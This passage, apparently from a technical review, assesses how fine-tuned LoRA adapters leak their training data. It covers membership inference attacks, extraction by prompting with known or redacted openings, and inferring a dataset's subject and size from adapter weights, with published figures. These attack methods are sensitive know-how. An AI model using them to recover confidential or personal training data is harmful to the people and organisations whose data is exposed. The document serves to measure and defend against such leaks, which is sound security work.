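In an invented example, a notebook page has six wrong positions, with changes of +0.6, +0.5, −0.1, +0.4, −0.2 and +0.3. Then P is 1.8, N is 0.3 and the ratio is 6. On a page not used to train the adapter, the changes might be +0.5, −0.4, +0.1, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.2, which gives a ratio of 1. A ratio works better than a plain sum because a text full of rare words tends to have large changes in both directions. Multiplying every change by ten would multiply the sum by ten but leave the ratio the same.

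Most of the signal comes from positions where the model's first choice is wrong, because training pushes hardest on correct tokens that the model considers unlikely. Each training step raises the model's raw score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.10 therefore gets a push 18 times as strong as one with a probability of 0.95 (0.90 versus 0.05). Often this is not enough to make the correct token the model's first choice, but it leaves the token's probability higher than under the base model. Texts outside the training set get no direct push, and their probabilities drift both up and down as the model learns from other texts.

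Ilić and colleagues tested this on a Llama-2 7B adapter trained on AG News. Where the model predicted the wrong token, the correct token had moved up the model's ranking 56.4 percent of the time in training texts and 47.7 percent of the time in other texts. Where the model predicted correctly, the figures were 15.1 and 13.1 percent. The gap of about 9 percentage points is weak evidence at a single token, but an attacker can combine the evidence from dozens of tokens in a passage.

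The ratio matters less than the choice of positions. On a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the attack had an AUC of 0.895 at wrong positions and 0.797 at right positions, while other ways of combining the wrong positions gave between 0.877 and 0.904. The choice of base model also matters. AUC fell to 0.789 when Ilić and colleagues compared the target with a smaller related model, and to 0.591 with a model of random weights. A laboratory can therefore make this attack harder by keeping its base model private, though a thief could still try a public model of similar design.

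Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, give another reason why averaging over a whole text hides the signal. They compared predictions of 10 million tokens before and after fine-tuning. The biggest improvements were on the field's common vocabulary, in training texts and other texts alike, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. An electrolyte adapter would likewise make the names of salts and solvents more probable in any electrolyte paper, including a competitor's.

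One attack slides short windows along the text and counts how many indicate that the text was in the training data. Each window counts equally, however strong its evidence. Averaged over eleven datasets, the attack identified 14.6 percent of the training texts at a 1 percent false positive rate, compared with 5.2 percent for the strongest earlier attack.

### Do adapters leak less than full fine-tuning?

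Researchers have disagreed about whether these attacks work on adapters. According to Ran and colleagues, an earlier comparison by Wen and colleagues reported that adapters were invulnerable, but it used only one attack. An AUC of 0.775 shows that adapters are not immune. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that adapters leak less than full fine-tuning does.

Ilić and colleagues trained three models both ways on XSum, a collection of news articles. They used rank-16 adapters and gave both methods 10,000 passages of 128 tokens, three passes over the data and the same learning rate. EZ-MIA then found these shares of the training passages:

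| Model | Full fine-tuning, 1% false positives | Adapter, 1% false positives | Adapter, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 4.3% |

The adapters leaked far less in every case. But the gap shrank from 55-fold on the smallest model to 13-fold and then 6-fold on the largest, so the protection might disappear on an even larger model.

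The table can't settle that. It covers only three models, from two families. The attack found nearly all the training passages of the larger fully fine-tuned models, so the ratio could only fall as the adapters' figures rose. Every adapter also had rank 16, so the larger models had larger adapters with more room to store text. When Ran and colleagues kept the number of adapter parameters roughly constant, the risk rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then fell. In further tests by Ilić and colleagues on medical abstracts, EZ-MIA found 46.4 percent of the training passages from an adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model but 6.5 percent on a 14-billion-parameter one. A reassuring result on a very small model is therefore weak evidence that a 7-billion-parameter one is safe.

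The adapters may also have leaked less partly because they had learned less. An organisation trains an adapter until it is useful, so it is fairer to compare models that perform equally well. *SOFT* (2025) did this with Pythia-6.9B, training the adapter for five passes so that it matched the fully fine-tuned model's performance. The adapter still leaked less, but some attacks that compare the model with a reference remained effective. Lu and colleagues found that leakage increases with the adapter's rank. At a 1 percent false positive rate, their best attack identified 5.8 percent of the training texts at rank 32 and 9.2 percent at rank 64.

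The kind of text can matter as much as the training method. EZ-MIA found 46.7 percent of the training passages from Llama-2 adapters trained on AG News, but only 9.4 percent from adapters trained with the same settings on Wikipedia articles. For Enron's company emails, probably the closest match to an organisation's internal documents, it found only 3.3 percent from an adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model. The AUC was 0.886, so the attack did detect a difference between training emails and others, but it could not confidently identify most of the training emails.

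### Learned attacks

A later attack suggests that some of these figures are low more because the attack was weak than because the adapter was safe. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made score with a trained classifier, LT-MIA. An attacker can create as many labelled examples as they want for training the classifier by fine-tuning a public model on public text, since they then know exactly which texts were in the training data.

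The researchers trained the classifier on 30 combinations of model and dataset. For each token, the classifier takes 154 numbers as input, such as the loss under each model and the rank of the true token. It has fewer than 500,000 parameters and needs no retraining for a new target.

They tested it on models and datasets that it had never seen. These are the results for rank-16 adapters on all attention and feed-forward layers of Mistral 7B:

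| Training data | EZ-MIA, 1% false positives | LT-MIA, 1% false positives | LT-MIA, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum news | 54.0% | 84.8% | 66.7% |
| Wikipedia | 8.2% | 66.6% | 42.8% |
| Computer code | 19.2% | 25.9% | 9.2% |
| AG News | 14.0% | 25.7% | 3.6% |

On Wikipedia articles, the newer attack, LT-MIA, found eight times as many of the same adapter's training passages as EZ-MIA. EZ-MIA had a high AUC (0.910) but a low true positive rate on these articles, as it did on the Enron emails. A learned attack like LT-MIA might therefore find many more of the emails, although LT-MIA was not tested on them.

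The results also suggest that a laboratory should not count on a sixfold reduction just because it uses adapters. In the same experiments, LT-MIA found 80.9 percent of the XSum passages used to train a fully fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, slightly fewer than it found for the Mistral adapter. This comparison is rough because the base models differ. The fully fine-tuned Llama-2 was also trained at half the learning rate of the model for which EZ-MIA found 99.0 percent.

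Ilić and colleagues scrambled different groups of the classifier's inputs, and its accuracy fell most when they scrambled the inputs that compare the base model with the fine-tuned one. The attack is therefore weaker on texts the base model already knows from its original training, because fine-tuning on them changes the model less. Private notebooks lack the protection this gives famous Wikipedia articles, so in this respect the experiments may understate the risk to an organisation's secrets.

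The compute needed to attack other kinds of models is also falling. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) describes LIBRA, an attack on models that process both images and text. LIBRA replaces the many comparison models that some strong attacks need with estimates from a single adapter training run.

### Attackers who can only send queries

EZ-MIA and LT-MIA both need the adapted model's probabilities for text that the attacker supplies, but not the adapter file. LT-MIA needs these probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues note that vLLM, a common program for running language models, has an option that returns the probability of every token in a prompt. The laboratory should prevent ordinary users from turning this option on.

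The attack by Lu and colleagues works without the base model. It relies on a model having little left to learn from text it has already trained on. They fine-tuned a model on medical questions, then briefly trained it further on a mixture of old and new questions. The loss fell by an average of 0.125 for the old questions and 0.368 for the new ones.

An outsider can't retrain the laboratory's model, but can imitate the effect of retraining by putting a hint in the prompt, such as the same answer with some of its words masked. If the hint makes the full answer much more probable, the model probably had not trained on it. Lu and colleagues adapted this test for attackers who see only the model's text, estimating the probabilities from how close the model's words were in meaning to the true ones. Their version reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.94 on three datasets. Those models were fully fine-tuned,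 so adapters would probably give lower figures.

### Long lists and short lists

Suppose a thief has the electrolyte adapter and 100,000 candidate passages, of which 1,000 were in the training data. At the rates EZ-MIA reached with Llama-2 on XSum, the attack flags 17.6 percent of the 1,000 training passages, or 176. It also flags 1 percent of the other 99,000, or 990. Only about 15 percent of the flagged passages were in the training data, and the thief cannot tell which.

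A stricter threshold or a stronger attack improves the result:

| Attack and adapter | False positive rate | Correct hits | False hits | Share of hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-MIA, Llama-2 | 1% | 176 | 990 | 15% |
| EZ-MIA, Llama-2 | 0.1% | 43 | 99 | 30% |
| LT-MIA, Mistral | 1% | 848 | 990 | 46% |
| LT-MIA, Mistral | 0.1% | 667 | 99 | 87% |

The last row uses the best result on any adapter in these studies. With the weaker AG News result, the same threshold would give 36 correct hits and 99 false ones.

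A hit multiplies the odds that a passage was in the training data by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 17.6 here. In the long list, those odds start at 1 to 99, so a hit raises them to only about 1 to 6.

Suppose instead that a thief has 20 reports from an earlier break-in and thinks each has a 50 percent chance of having been in the training data. At the same rates, a hit is about 95 percent likely to be correct. A miss is much less informative because the attack overlooks more than 80 percent of the training texts, so it only lowers the probability from 50 to about 45 percent.

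These rates also apply to passages of 128 tokens, but a thief will often have a whole document. A 10,000-word memo contains about 100 such passages. If the laboratory trained on the memo, the attack should flag around 18 of them, compared with about one if it did not. The real difference would be less clear, because passages from the same document resemble each other, so mistakes will tend to occur together. Even so, the attack could be quite reliable for a long report despite being unreliable for a single passage.

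A thief with a long list of candidate documents could shorten it by learning the adapter's subject. If the adapter was trained on battery research, for example, the thief could drop every document on other subjects. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify the field of an adapter's training data. The classifier worked better with the adapted model's outputs and internal activations than with statistics of the weights.

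To choose a threshold, the thief still needs texts that are similar in kind to the candidates and known not to be in the training data. If a thief sets the threshold with newspaper articles, almost any paper on electrolytes may pass it, because the adapter has made the whole field's vocabulary more probable. The published tests avoid this problem by taking both groups of texts from the same collection, which an outsider often can't do. Near-copies cause another kind of error. If the laboratory trained on a draft, the attack may also flag the final report. That counts as a false positive, but the thief learns almost the same thing from it as from a correct match.

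Training documents are also easier to detect when the training set is smaller. With adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, EZ-MIA's AUC fell from 0.870 for 10,000 training passages to 0.797 for 50,000 and 0.724 for 250,000. The electrolyte project's 300 memos come to about 30,000 passages, so a compartment of that size would be near the more exposed end of this range. The risk can also depend on a document's position in the training order. When Lu and colleagues trained with a constant learning rate and a fixed order, the texts at the end of each pass were the easiest to detect.

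### When membership alone is a serious leak

For much of a laboratory's training data, it would do little harm if an attacker correctly identified a document as having been used. A rival gains nothing by learning that the electrolyte adapter was trained on a well-known textbook. But even a list of published papers could be revealing if most of them concern one unusual additive.

The leak is serious when a document's presence in the compartment is itself secret. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) gives private code, medical records and personal correspondence as examples. If a compartment holds staff complaints, detecting that a letter was in its training data could confirm that the letter's author had complained. If a competitor's confidential specification turns out to have been in the electrolyte data, the competitor has grounds for a lawsuit.

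Membership can also be evidence that a document is genuine. Someone selling a stolen report may struggle to convince a buyer that it is real. If the report scores far above similar texts on the laboratory's adapter, the buyer has good evidence that it came from the project, and the laboratory can't easily deny it.

An attacker can also write candidate sentences. Someone who knows that the notebooks give the best concentration of an additive, but doesn't know the figure, could write the sentence with 1 percent, 2 percent, 3 percent and so on, and see which version gains most from the adapter. The experiments above didn't test this, and the signal might be weak because the versions would differ by only a token or two. However, the attacker would test only a handful of candidates instead of 100,000, and a correct guess would reveal the secret itself.

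## Can the training text be recovered by prompting the adapted model?

An attacker can sometimes get an adapted model to reproduce its training text, but in published results the frequency ranges from almost never to almost always. Adapters for the small GPT-2 models copied practically nothing when researchers had them generate text freely. An adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, given a person's name, produced on average the first 9.8 digits of that person's 10-digit identity number. Differences in training and prompting probably explain most of this gap. A compartment adapter is more like the second case, because the laboratory trains it to supply facts from its data.

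### Two ways to extract text

In undirected extraction, the attacker has the model generate text freely many times, then has to pick out the real training text, for example by membership inference. This requires no knowledge of the documents, but the attacker can't choose which text to recover.

In directed extraction, the attacker supplies a known opening or a question and checks whether the model writes the rest of the training text. Researchers usually test this by splitting a training text they already have into an opening of k tokens and a continuation. They give the model the opening and count the continuation as extracted if the model writes it. Most use greedy decoding, so each opening gets one attempt.

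A real attacker has to find or guess an opening, which is easier when documents follow a standard form. If every page of the electrolyte notebooks starts with the same header and an experiment number, a rival who has seen one page can write hundreds of openings. *CTIGuardian* (2025) simulates an attacker who has a sanitized copy of the training data, from which software has removed names and other sensitive details. The attacker uses the remaining text as openings, and the fine-tuned model may fill in the removed details. A laboratory that published a redacted report would give attackers the same kind of material. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares openings with prompts built around a topic, as part of an attack that also plants poisoned examples in the training data.

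Free sampling is a poor way to find one particular document. Even if every sample reproduced one of the electrolyte project's 30,000 or so passages, each equally likely, 1,000 samples would have only about a 3 percent chance of including a given passage. A thief who holds the adapter and the base model could draw a million samples, which would almost certainly include that passage. Limiting the number of queries therefore helps a lot against free sampling, but much less against a directed prompt that works the first time.

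A single greedy attempt can also understate the risk. If a model that samples each word according to its probability would write the correct continuation 1 percent of the time, greedy decoding may well miss it, but an attacker who samples 300 times has a 95 percent chance of getting it at least once.

### What counts as a copy

Measures based on wording can misjudge whether a model has leaked a secret. Suppose a notebook says that adding 2 percent of a salt before drying doubled the cell's life. If the model answers that cells last twice as long with 2 percent salt mixed in before the drying step, it has revealed the secret, but these measures miss the leak because hardly any of the wording matches. They also count a leak when the model repeats the notebook's sentence with 3 percent instead of 2, because nearly every word matches even though the amount is wrong.

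Researchers have used several measures, each with its own threshold:

| Measure | What it compares | Usual threshold for a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Tokens, in order | Every token of the continuation |
| BLEU | Short runs of words that the two texts share | A score above 0.75 |
| Edit similarity | Characters one would have to change to turn one text into the other | 0.9 or higher |
| Plagiarism detection | Matching passages, including reworded or condensed ones | The detector's own rules |
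| Sentence similarity | The general meaning of two texts, which a separate model turns into lists of numbers | A score above 0.8 |

The plagiarism detector sorts its findings into verbatim copies, paraphrases (with synonyms or a changed word order) and copied ideas, where the key points reappear in shorter or longer form. Sentence similarity is the loosest of the five measures. It can detect a paraphrase, but it also gives fairly high scores to texts that only share a subject.

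Exposure is a further measure, for which the model doesn't have to write the secret at all. Researchers plant a random phrase in the training data and rank it against other possible phrases by the probability the trained model gives each one:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted phrase)

Exposure measures how highly a model ranks a phrase by probability among a set of candidates, and a phrase that ranks first among 1,024 has an exposure of 10. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) planted phrases of three random words in a collection of paper abstracts and fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on it for five passes. Phrases planted only once reached an average exposure of 24, equivalent to ranking in the top one in 17 million, while phrases that were not planted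 averaged about 1.4. An attacker who can list the candidates, such as all the passwords that follow a company's usual pattern, could use such a ranking even if the model never wrote the password unprompted.

### Adapters that copied almost nothing

Wang and Li (2025) report the most reassuring results in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on scientific papers from 2023, which GPT-2 could not have seen in its original training. They made ten passes over the data and used rank-16 adapters on the attention layers. They drew 1,000 samples from each model, using only a start-of-text marker as the prompt, and ran the plagiarism detector on the output.

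One experiment tested the effect of repetition by filling a training set of fixed size with fewer texts, each repeated up to 20 times. With full fine-tuning and 20 repetitions, GPT-2 Small paraphrased its training data in more than 50 percent of samples. With adapters, the rate stayed close to zero at every model size and level of repetition.

Sentence similarity scores showed the same pattern. After full fine-tuning on texts repeated five times or more, some samples scored near 1, an almost perfect match to a training text. The adapters' samples mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.5, even when texts were repeated twenty times. Wang and Li also trained adapters for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on conversations between patients and doctors. With the larger model, fewer than five samples scored above 0.8.

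These results may not hold for the laboratory's adapter. The GPT-2 adapters had only about 1.2 million parameters, even if they covered all four attention matrices in each layer of GPT-2 Small, while full fine-tuning updated 124 million. The laboratory's adapter has 42 million, mostly in MLP layers, where adapters store more. The test was also undirected, so the GPT-2 adapters may have stored passages that did not appear in the 1,000 free samples. Wang and Li say that stronger attacks might extract more.

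The tests on Llama models are even weaker evidence, because they used only sentence similarity and had no fully fine-tuned model for comparison. The adapted versions of the 1B model had a lower median similarity to the training data than the base model did. The base model had not been trained on these conversations, so training is unlikely to have removed knowledge of them. The similarity scores probably reflected subject and style, which makes them a poor measure of how much an adapter has stored.

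It is also unclear how much some of these adapters learned. On the patient conversations, Wang and Li measured how closely GPT-2's replies overlapped with the doctors' real ones. The score rose from 0.081 to 0.082 after they trained an adapter on 10,000 examples. Full fine-tuning reached only 0.084, so the score was not very sensitive, but it provides no evidence that the adapter learned much that it could have leaked.

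### Directed prompts with medical records

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*. They mixed medical records about 296 patients into three sets of medical questions and answers, and included 30 percent of the records ten times each. After training, they gave each model between 10 and 500 tokens of a record and checked whether it wrote the next 50. Before training, the models did so for fewer than 0.06 percent of the test sequences, so almost everything they reproduced afterwards came from the training.

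The study focused mainly on federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without exchanging their data. It simulated three participants and five rounds of training, then repeated the experiment with all the data in one place. It used rank-16 adapters on the attention and MLP layers of models from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, with further tests at 70 billion. In federated learning, the adapters cut memorization by up to a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy on medical exam questions. They also reduced memorization when all the data was in one place, as it is at the laboratory.

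Adapters reduced memorization by tenfold at best compared with full fine-tuning. The reduction was smaller for Mistral 7B than for Llama 2 7B, although the models are about the same size. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the BLEU-based memorization score fell from 0.55 to 0.17 on legal documents but only from 0.55 to 0.50 on financial ones. Memorization rose when the prompt contained a longer opening from the record, when records were repeated in the training data, and when training ran for more rounds. In the first round or two, a few of the adapters memorized slightly more than full fine-tuning did.

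Rank made a large difference. These are the results for adapters on Llama 3.2 3B:

| Rank | Exact matches, records included once | Exact matches, records included ten times | BLEU above 0.75, records included ten times | Accuracy on medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 2.0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 6.2% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 37.9% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37.4% | 51.1% | 51.0% |
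| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| 1024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 62.3% | 53.0% |

Bossy and colleagues found that the model reproduced a record word for word less than 1 percent of the time, at every rank, if the record appeared once in the training data. If the record appeared ten times, the model reproduced it about half the time at the highest ranks. They lowered the learning rate as they raised the rank, so differences between ranks may not be due to rank alone.

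In the table's rank-16 row, the adapter produced near-copies (a BLEU score above 0.75) of 6 percent of the repeated records, but the same paper reports higher rates for the same rank and model. To test additional protections, Bossy and colleagues first trained adapters without them for comparison, and these produced near-copies of between 29 and 42 percent of the repeated records. They were also more accurate on the exams, at 52 to 56 percent. The learning rate may explain much of the difference, since Bossy and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen one can lead to significant memorization. In one of these comparisons, full fine-tuning produced near-copies of 62 percent of the repeated records, roughly twice the adapter's 29 percent, at about the same accuracy.

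Bossy and colleagues suggest that Wang and Li found almost no copying because GPT-2 is small, and that adapters may start to memorize only above a certain model size. Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 Small copied a great deal after full fine-tuning. The number of adapter parameters, their placement and the undirected prompts probably all contributed.

### Adapters that reproduced their data

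Segal and colleagues developed a method that limits how much a fine-tuned model can reveal, and to test it they needed models that had memorized a lot. One of their datasets pairs invented names with random 10-digit identity numbers. The attacker knows a name and the format of the records and prompts the model with both. The attacker then adds the model's next token to the prompt and repeats until the number is complete.

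The researchers trained rank-64 adapters on all the linear layers of Llama 2 7B, making 20 passes over 3,000 examples. Without protection, the attack recovered an average of 9.79 of the 10 digits before the first mistake, while random guessing would recover about 0.11. The paper concludes that "LoRA did not prevent memorization".

A fully fine-tuned version of the same model revealed 7.4 digits on average and the complete number for 73 percent of names. The adapter therefore leaked more, but the two runs differed in several ways. Full fine-tuning took 50 passes over the training data and used long sequences that each joined many examples. With long sequences, the adapter memorized too little for the researchers to test their protection properly, so they switched to short sequences of one example each. That change was enough to make the adapter memorize almost everything.

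A rank-64 adapter on this model has about 160 million parameters, four times as many as a rank-16 adapter. But 3,000 random 10-digit numbers contain only about 100,000 bits, which would fit in roughly 50,000 parameters at 2 bits each, so the laboratory's smaller adapter would also have far more room than it needed.

Adapters have also leaked more than full fine-tuning when both had the same number of passes. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, studied LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two diffusion language models. Because these models can fill in gaps anywhere in a text, an attacker can reveal the beginning and end of a passage and ask for the middle. The researchers made five passes over 10,000 texts, with either rank-64 adapters or full fine-tuning. They then hid the middle 50 tokens of 100-token passages. They did the same with company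 emails whose hidden part contained an email address or phone number:

| Model and training | Middle recovered exactly | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.41% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| LLaDA-8B, adapter | 0.72% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| Dream-7B, full fine-tuning | 0.14% | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| Dream-7B, adapter | 0.34% | 2.7% | 3.5% |

The adapters reproduced more exact text with both models, but the results for contact details were mixed. The absolute numbers are small, since 0.72 percent of the 5,000 test passages is only 36. The adapters' higher peak learning rate may explain part of the difference. Still, the table contradicts any general rule that adapters copy less.

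The type of prompt mattered more than the training method. Prompts that revealed both ends of a passage recovered about two to three times as much exact text as prompts that revealed the same number of tokens at the beginning. Wang and Asokan also removed only the contact details from emails, as in a redacted document, and gave these emails to the fully fine-tuned LLaDA. It restored 40.5 percent of the email addresses, compared with 1.4 percent before fine-tuning. They didn't run this test on adapters, so the result doesn't show how much an adapter would reveal.

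Ordinary language models cannot fill gaps in this way, but an attacker can get a similar benefit by trying several candidates. Wang and Asokan gave a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B the text before each email address and recovered 35.9 percent of the addresses. Recovery rose to about 50 percent when they sampled 16 candidates for each gap, added the text that followed, and kept the candidate that made the whole passage most probable. Someone who had stolen an adapter and a redacted report could do the same on their own computer.

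### Modules that data owners train separately

In *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), as in the laboratory's arrangement, each data owner trains a separate module on private data, and an operator can leave any module out. Each owner copies the feed-forward layers of a public model, trains the copy, and hands over the weights without the data. The combined model then uses a selection of the modules for each token. Each module is a full set of feed-forward layers with about 4.3 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the laboratory's adapter.

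Shi and colleagues tested whether someone could extract an owner's data from the shared weights. They took the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens for each. They counted a document as extracted if at least one continuation reached an edit similarity of 0.9:

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, no training on the mathematics collection | 0.1% |
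| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Separate model trained on the mathematics collection | 1.6% |
| Model overfitted to a small dataset for 100 passes | 60% |

The public model's 0.1 percent serves as a baseline, because some openings are so predictable that a model can complete them without having seen the document. The overfitted model shows that the attack works when a model has thoroughly memorized its data. Shi and colleagues conclude that extracting a large part of the data is difficult in practice, but that any module trained on private data may leak a small share of it. They recommend differential privacy for owners of sensitive data.

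FlexOlmo describes its extraction figures as likely upper bounds, because the mathematics collection was the smallest of its private datasets and the only one it names as getting three passes instead of one. That is reasonable for its own datasets, but the laboratory's data is much smaller. Three passes within a budget of 50 billion tokens imply about 17 billion different tokens, or roughly one module parameter for every four tokens. The electrolyte project's 300 memos come to about 4 million tokens, which gives its adapter around ten parameters per token, about 40 times the ratio for the FlexOlmo module. FlexOlmo's low extraction rate is therefore weak evidence about a small compartment, especially if the laboratory makes more than three passes.

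### Comparing leakage at equal knowledge

A low copying rate means little without a measure of what the adapter has learned, because an adapter that has learned nothing about its training data cannot leak it. As with membership inference, the fair comparison is between equally useful models, which here means an adapter and a fully fine-tuned model that have learned the private documents equally well.

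Bossy and colleagues partly addressed this question by tracking accuracy and memorization while training Llama 3.2 3B. At similar accuracy, the adapter memorized less than the fully fine-tuned model did. But they measured accuracy on public medical exams, which don't test knowledge of the patients in the planted records. A model could have done well on the exams and kept the records perfectly private by learning nothing from them.

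Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, made a stricter comparison. They adapted Pythia 1B by several methods, aiming for a similar loss on held-out texts from the same source, because membership attacks work better when the gap in loss between training texts and new ones is larger. On a collection of chat dialogues, with models trained without differential privacy, a simple membership attack that adjusts the loss with a reference model had an AUC of 0.94 against full fine-tuning and 0.51 against the adapter, hardly better than guessing. A stronger attack, which used a comparison model trained in the same way on other texts from the collection, reached 1.00 against full fine-tuning and 0.86 against the same adapter.

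The adapter leaked less than full fine-tuning at a similar loss, but someone who ran only the simple attack would have concluded that it leaked nothing. On German Wikipedia articles, the stronger attack reached 1.00 against both the adapter and the fully fine-tuned model. These attacks test membership, which is easier than extraction, but a weak extraction attack could also lead a laboratory to underestimate leakage.

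Two models with the same loss on held-out text may still have learned different amounts from the training data. For example, they may predict new chemistry notes equally well while only one can give the best concentration of the additive. To settle the question, researchers could write new questions about facts in the private documents, train both models until they answer the same share correctly, and then compare how much of the documents' wording each model reproduces. None of these studies made this comparison.

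A test of whether prompting recovers the exact wording of the training text might well favour adapters. The planted medical records did not help with the exam questions, so they were incidental, like a password in a script or a remark about a colleague in a notebook. Low-rank adapters tended to memorize less of this incidental material unless it appeared many times. This benefits a laboratory because its training data is likely to include many things the adapter doesn't need to know.

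Models that have learned a short fact equally well, though, also leak it equally. In the test with names and identity numbers, the adapter learned to give the right number for a name, so an attacker who asks for the number gets the same answer as an authorised user. The same is true of the facts that Pletenev and colleagues taught their small adapters.

An adapter trained on a secret electrolyte process could explain the process correctly without copying a sentence from its training text. Sentence similarity scores would probably be about the same for a correct explanation and one with the wrong temperature, and a server filter that blocks long copied strings would let a correct paraphrase through.

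A laboratory that wants to know what its adapter reveals should therefore ask the adapted model questions as well as search its output for copied training text. Staff could write questions with secret answers, ask the model each one with and without the adapter, and count how many more it answers correctly with the adapter on. They should word each question in several ways and include some vague ones, since an outsider may not know the right terms. They should expect a high score on secrets the chemists need for their work, but not on passwords or personal details.

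## What do an adapter's weights reveal, and does a thief need the base model?

An adapter cannot produce text on its own, so a thief without the base model can only analyse its weights. The weights may reveal the general kind of data used to train the adapter, and possibly how much, but researchers have not shown that anyone can recover a text document from them. A thief who has the base model can run the adapted model and query it without limit. Access to the base model therefore matters more than anything the thief could learn by analysing the weights.

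### What the file shows by itself

Anyone who opens an adapter file can read some information directly. The file normally labels each pair of matrices, A and B, with its layer, and the matrices' shapes give the adapter's rank and some of the base model's dimensions. The laboratory's file would show 32 layers with widths of 4,096, 1,024 and 14,336. Both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B match these figures, so the thief would have at least two candidates for the base model.

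The trained values are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues built W2T to predict an adapter's properties from them, and first had to deal with the fact that many different files can describe exactly the same adapter. If G is any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns, then

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

The model uses only the product BA. At rank 1, G is a single number, so doubling every value in B and halving every value in A leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. At higher ranks, G can also mix the columns of B with one another. A program that compares files number by number could therefore mistake two functionally identical adapters for unrelated ones.

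W2T therefore converts every adapter to a standard form, the singular value decomposition of BA:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

For each term, the further the model's internal state points in the direction v, the more of the direction u the adapter adds to the output, with σ setting the strength. The terms depend only on the product, so all equivalent files give the same list once a fixed rule sets their order and signs.

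Han and colleagues find the strengths without multiplying out BA, which would be slow because the product is as large as the weight matrix it changes. They use a QR decomposition to split B into a matrix of perpendicular columns and a small r-by-r matrix, then do the same with A turned on its side. Multiplying the two small matrices gives an r-by-r matrix that contains all the strengths and, at rank 16, has only 256 entries. In their test, this cut the time per decomposition from 73 milliseconds to 0.8.

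A neural network then learns to predict properties from the terms. When Han and colleagues skipped the conversion and gave the network the raw matrices, its accuracy on image adapters fell sharply. With the conversion, W2T achieved these results on adapters that it had not seen in training:

| Adapters | What W2T predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image model, trained on faces | Facial features in the training pictures | AUC 0.90 |
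| Image model, trained on birds | Traits of the birds | AUC 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on text with certain emotions | Which emotions | AUC 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on science questions | The adapter's test accuracy | Average error of 0.32 percentage points |

W2T could predict a text adapter's performance very precisely but could barely identify the emotions in its training text. Telling batteries from catalysts should be easier than telling one emotion from another, and another W2T experiment gives some support for that. In it, W2T took one adapter from a mix trained for science questions, yes/no questions, mathematics problems and programming, and ranked the others by their similarity to it. On a scale where 100 means the most relevant adapters came first, W2T scored 99 for science and 88 for programming, but only 51 for yes/no questions and 25 for mathematics. The high science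 score is partly due to W2T's earlier training on adapters for similar questions.

W2T learns to make these predictions from other adapters with known properties, which should share the stolen adapter's base or a close relative of it. When Han and colleagues trained W2T on adapters for one version of an image model and tested it on adapters for the next version, it lost little accuracy. If the laboratory's base is public, a thief can train their own collection of such adapters. If the base is private, the only suitable examples may be the laboratory's own adapters. A thief who stole many of these and already knew what some were for could try to use those to work out what the rest were for.

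### Estimating the size of the training set

Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, estimated how many pictures someone had used to train an image adapter. They found that smaller training sets tended to leave larger changes in the weights, probably because a model overfits a few pictures faster than many.

Their method uses the strengths σ described above. The attacker trains adapters on sets of known size, using the same base model as the target. For each layer of the target, the attacker finds the adapter with the most similar strengths and notes the size of its training set. Every layer contributes one vote, and the most common answer wins. The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image model:

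| Possible numbers of pictures | Correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.4 pictures |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.5 pictures |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 42 pictures |

Random guessing would be right 17 to 20 percent of the time. The attacker doesn't need many examples, since adapters trained on subsets of a single picture collection were enough to reach about 80 percent accuracy in the middle range.

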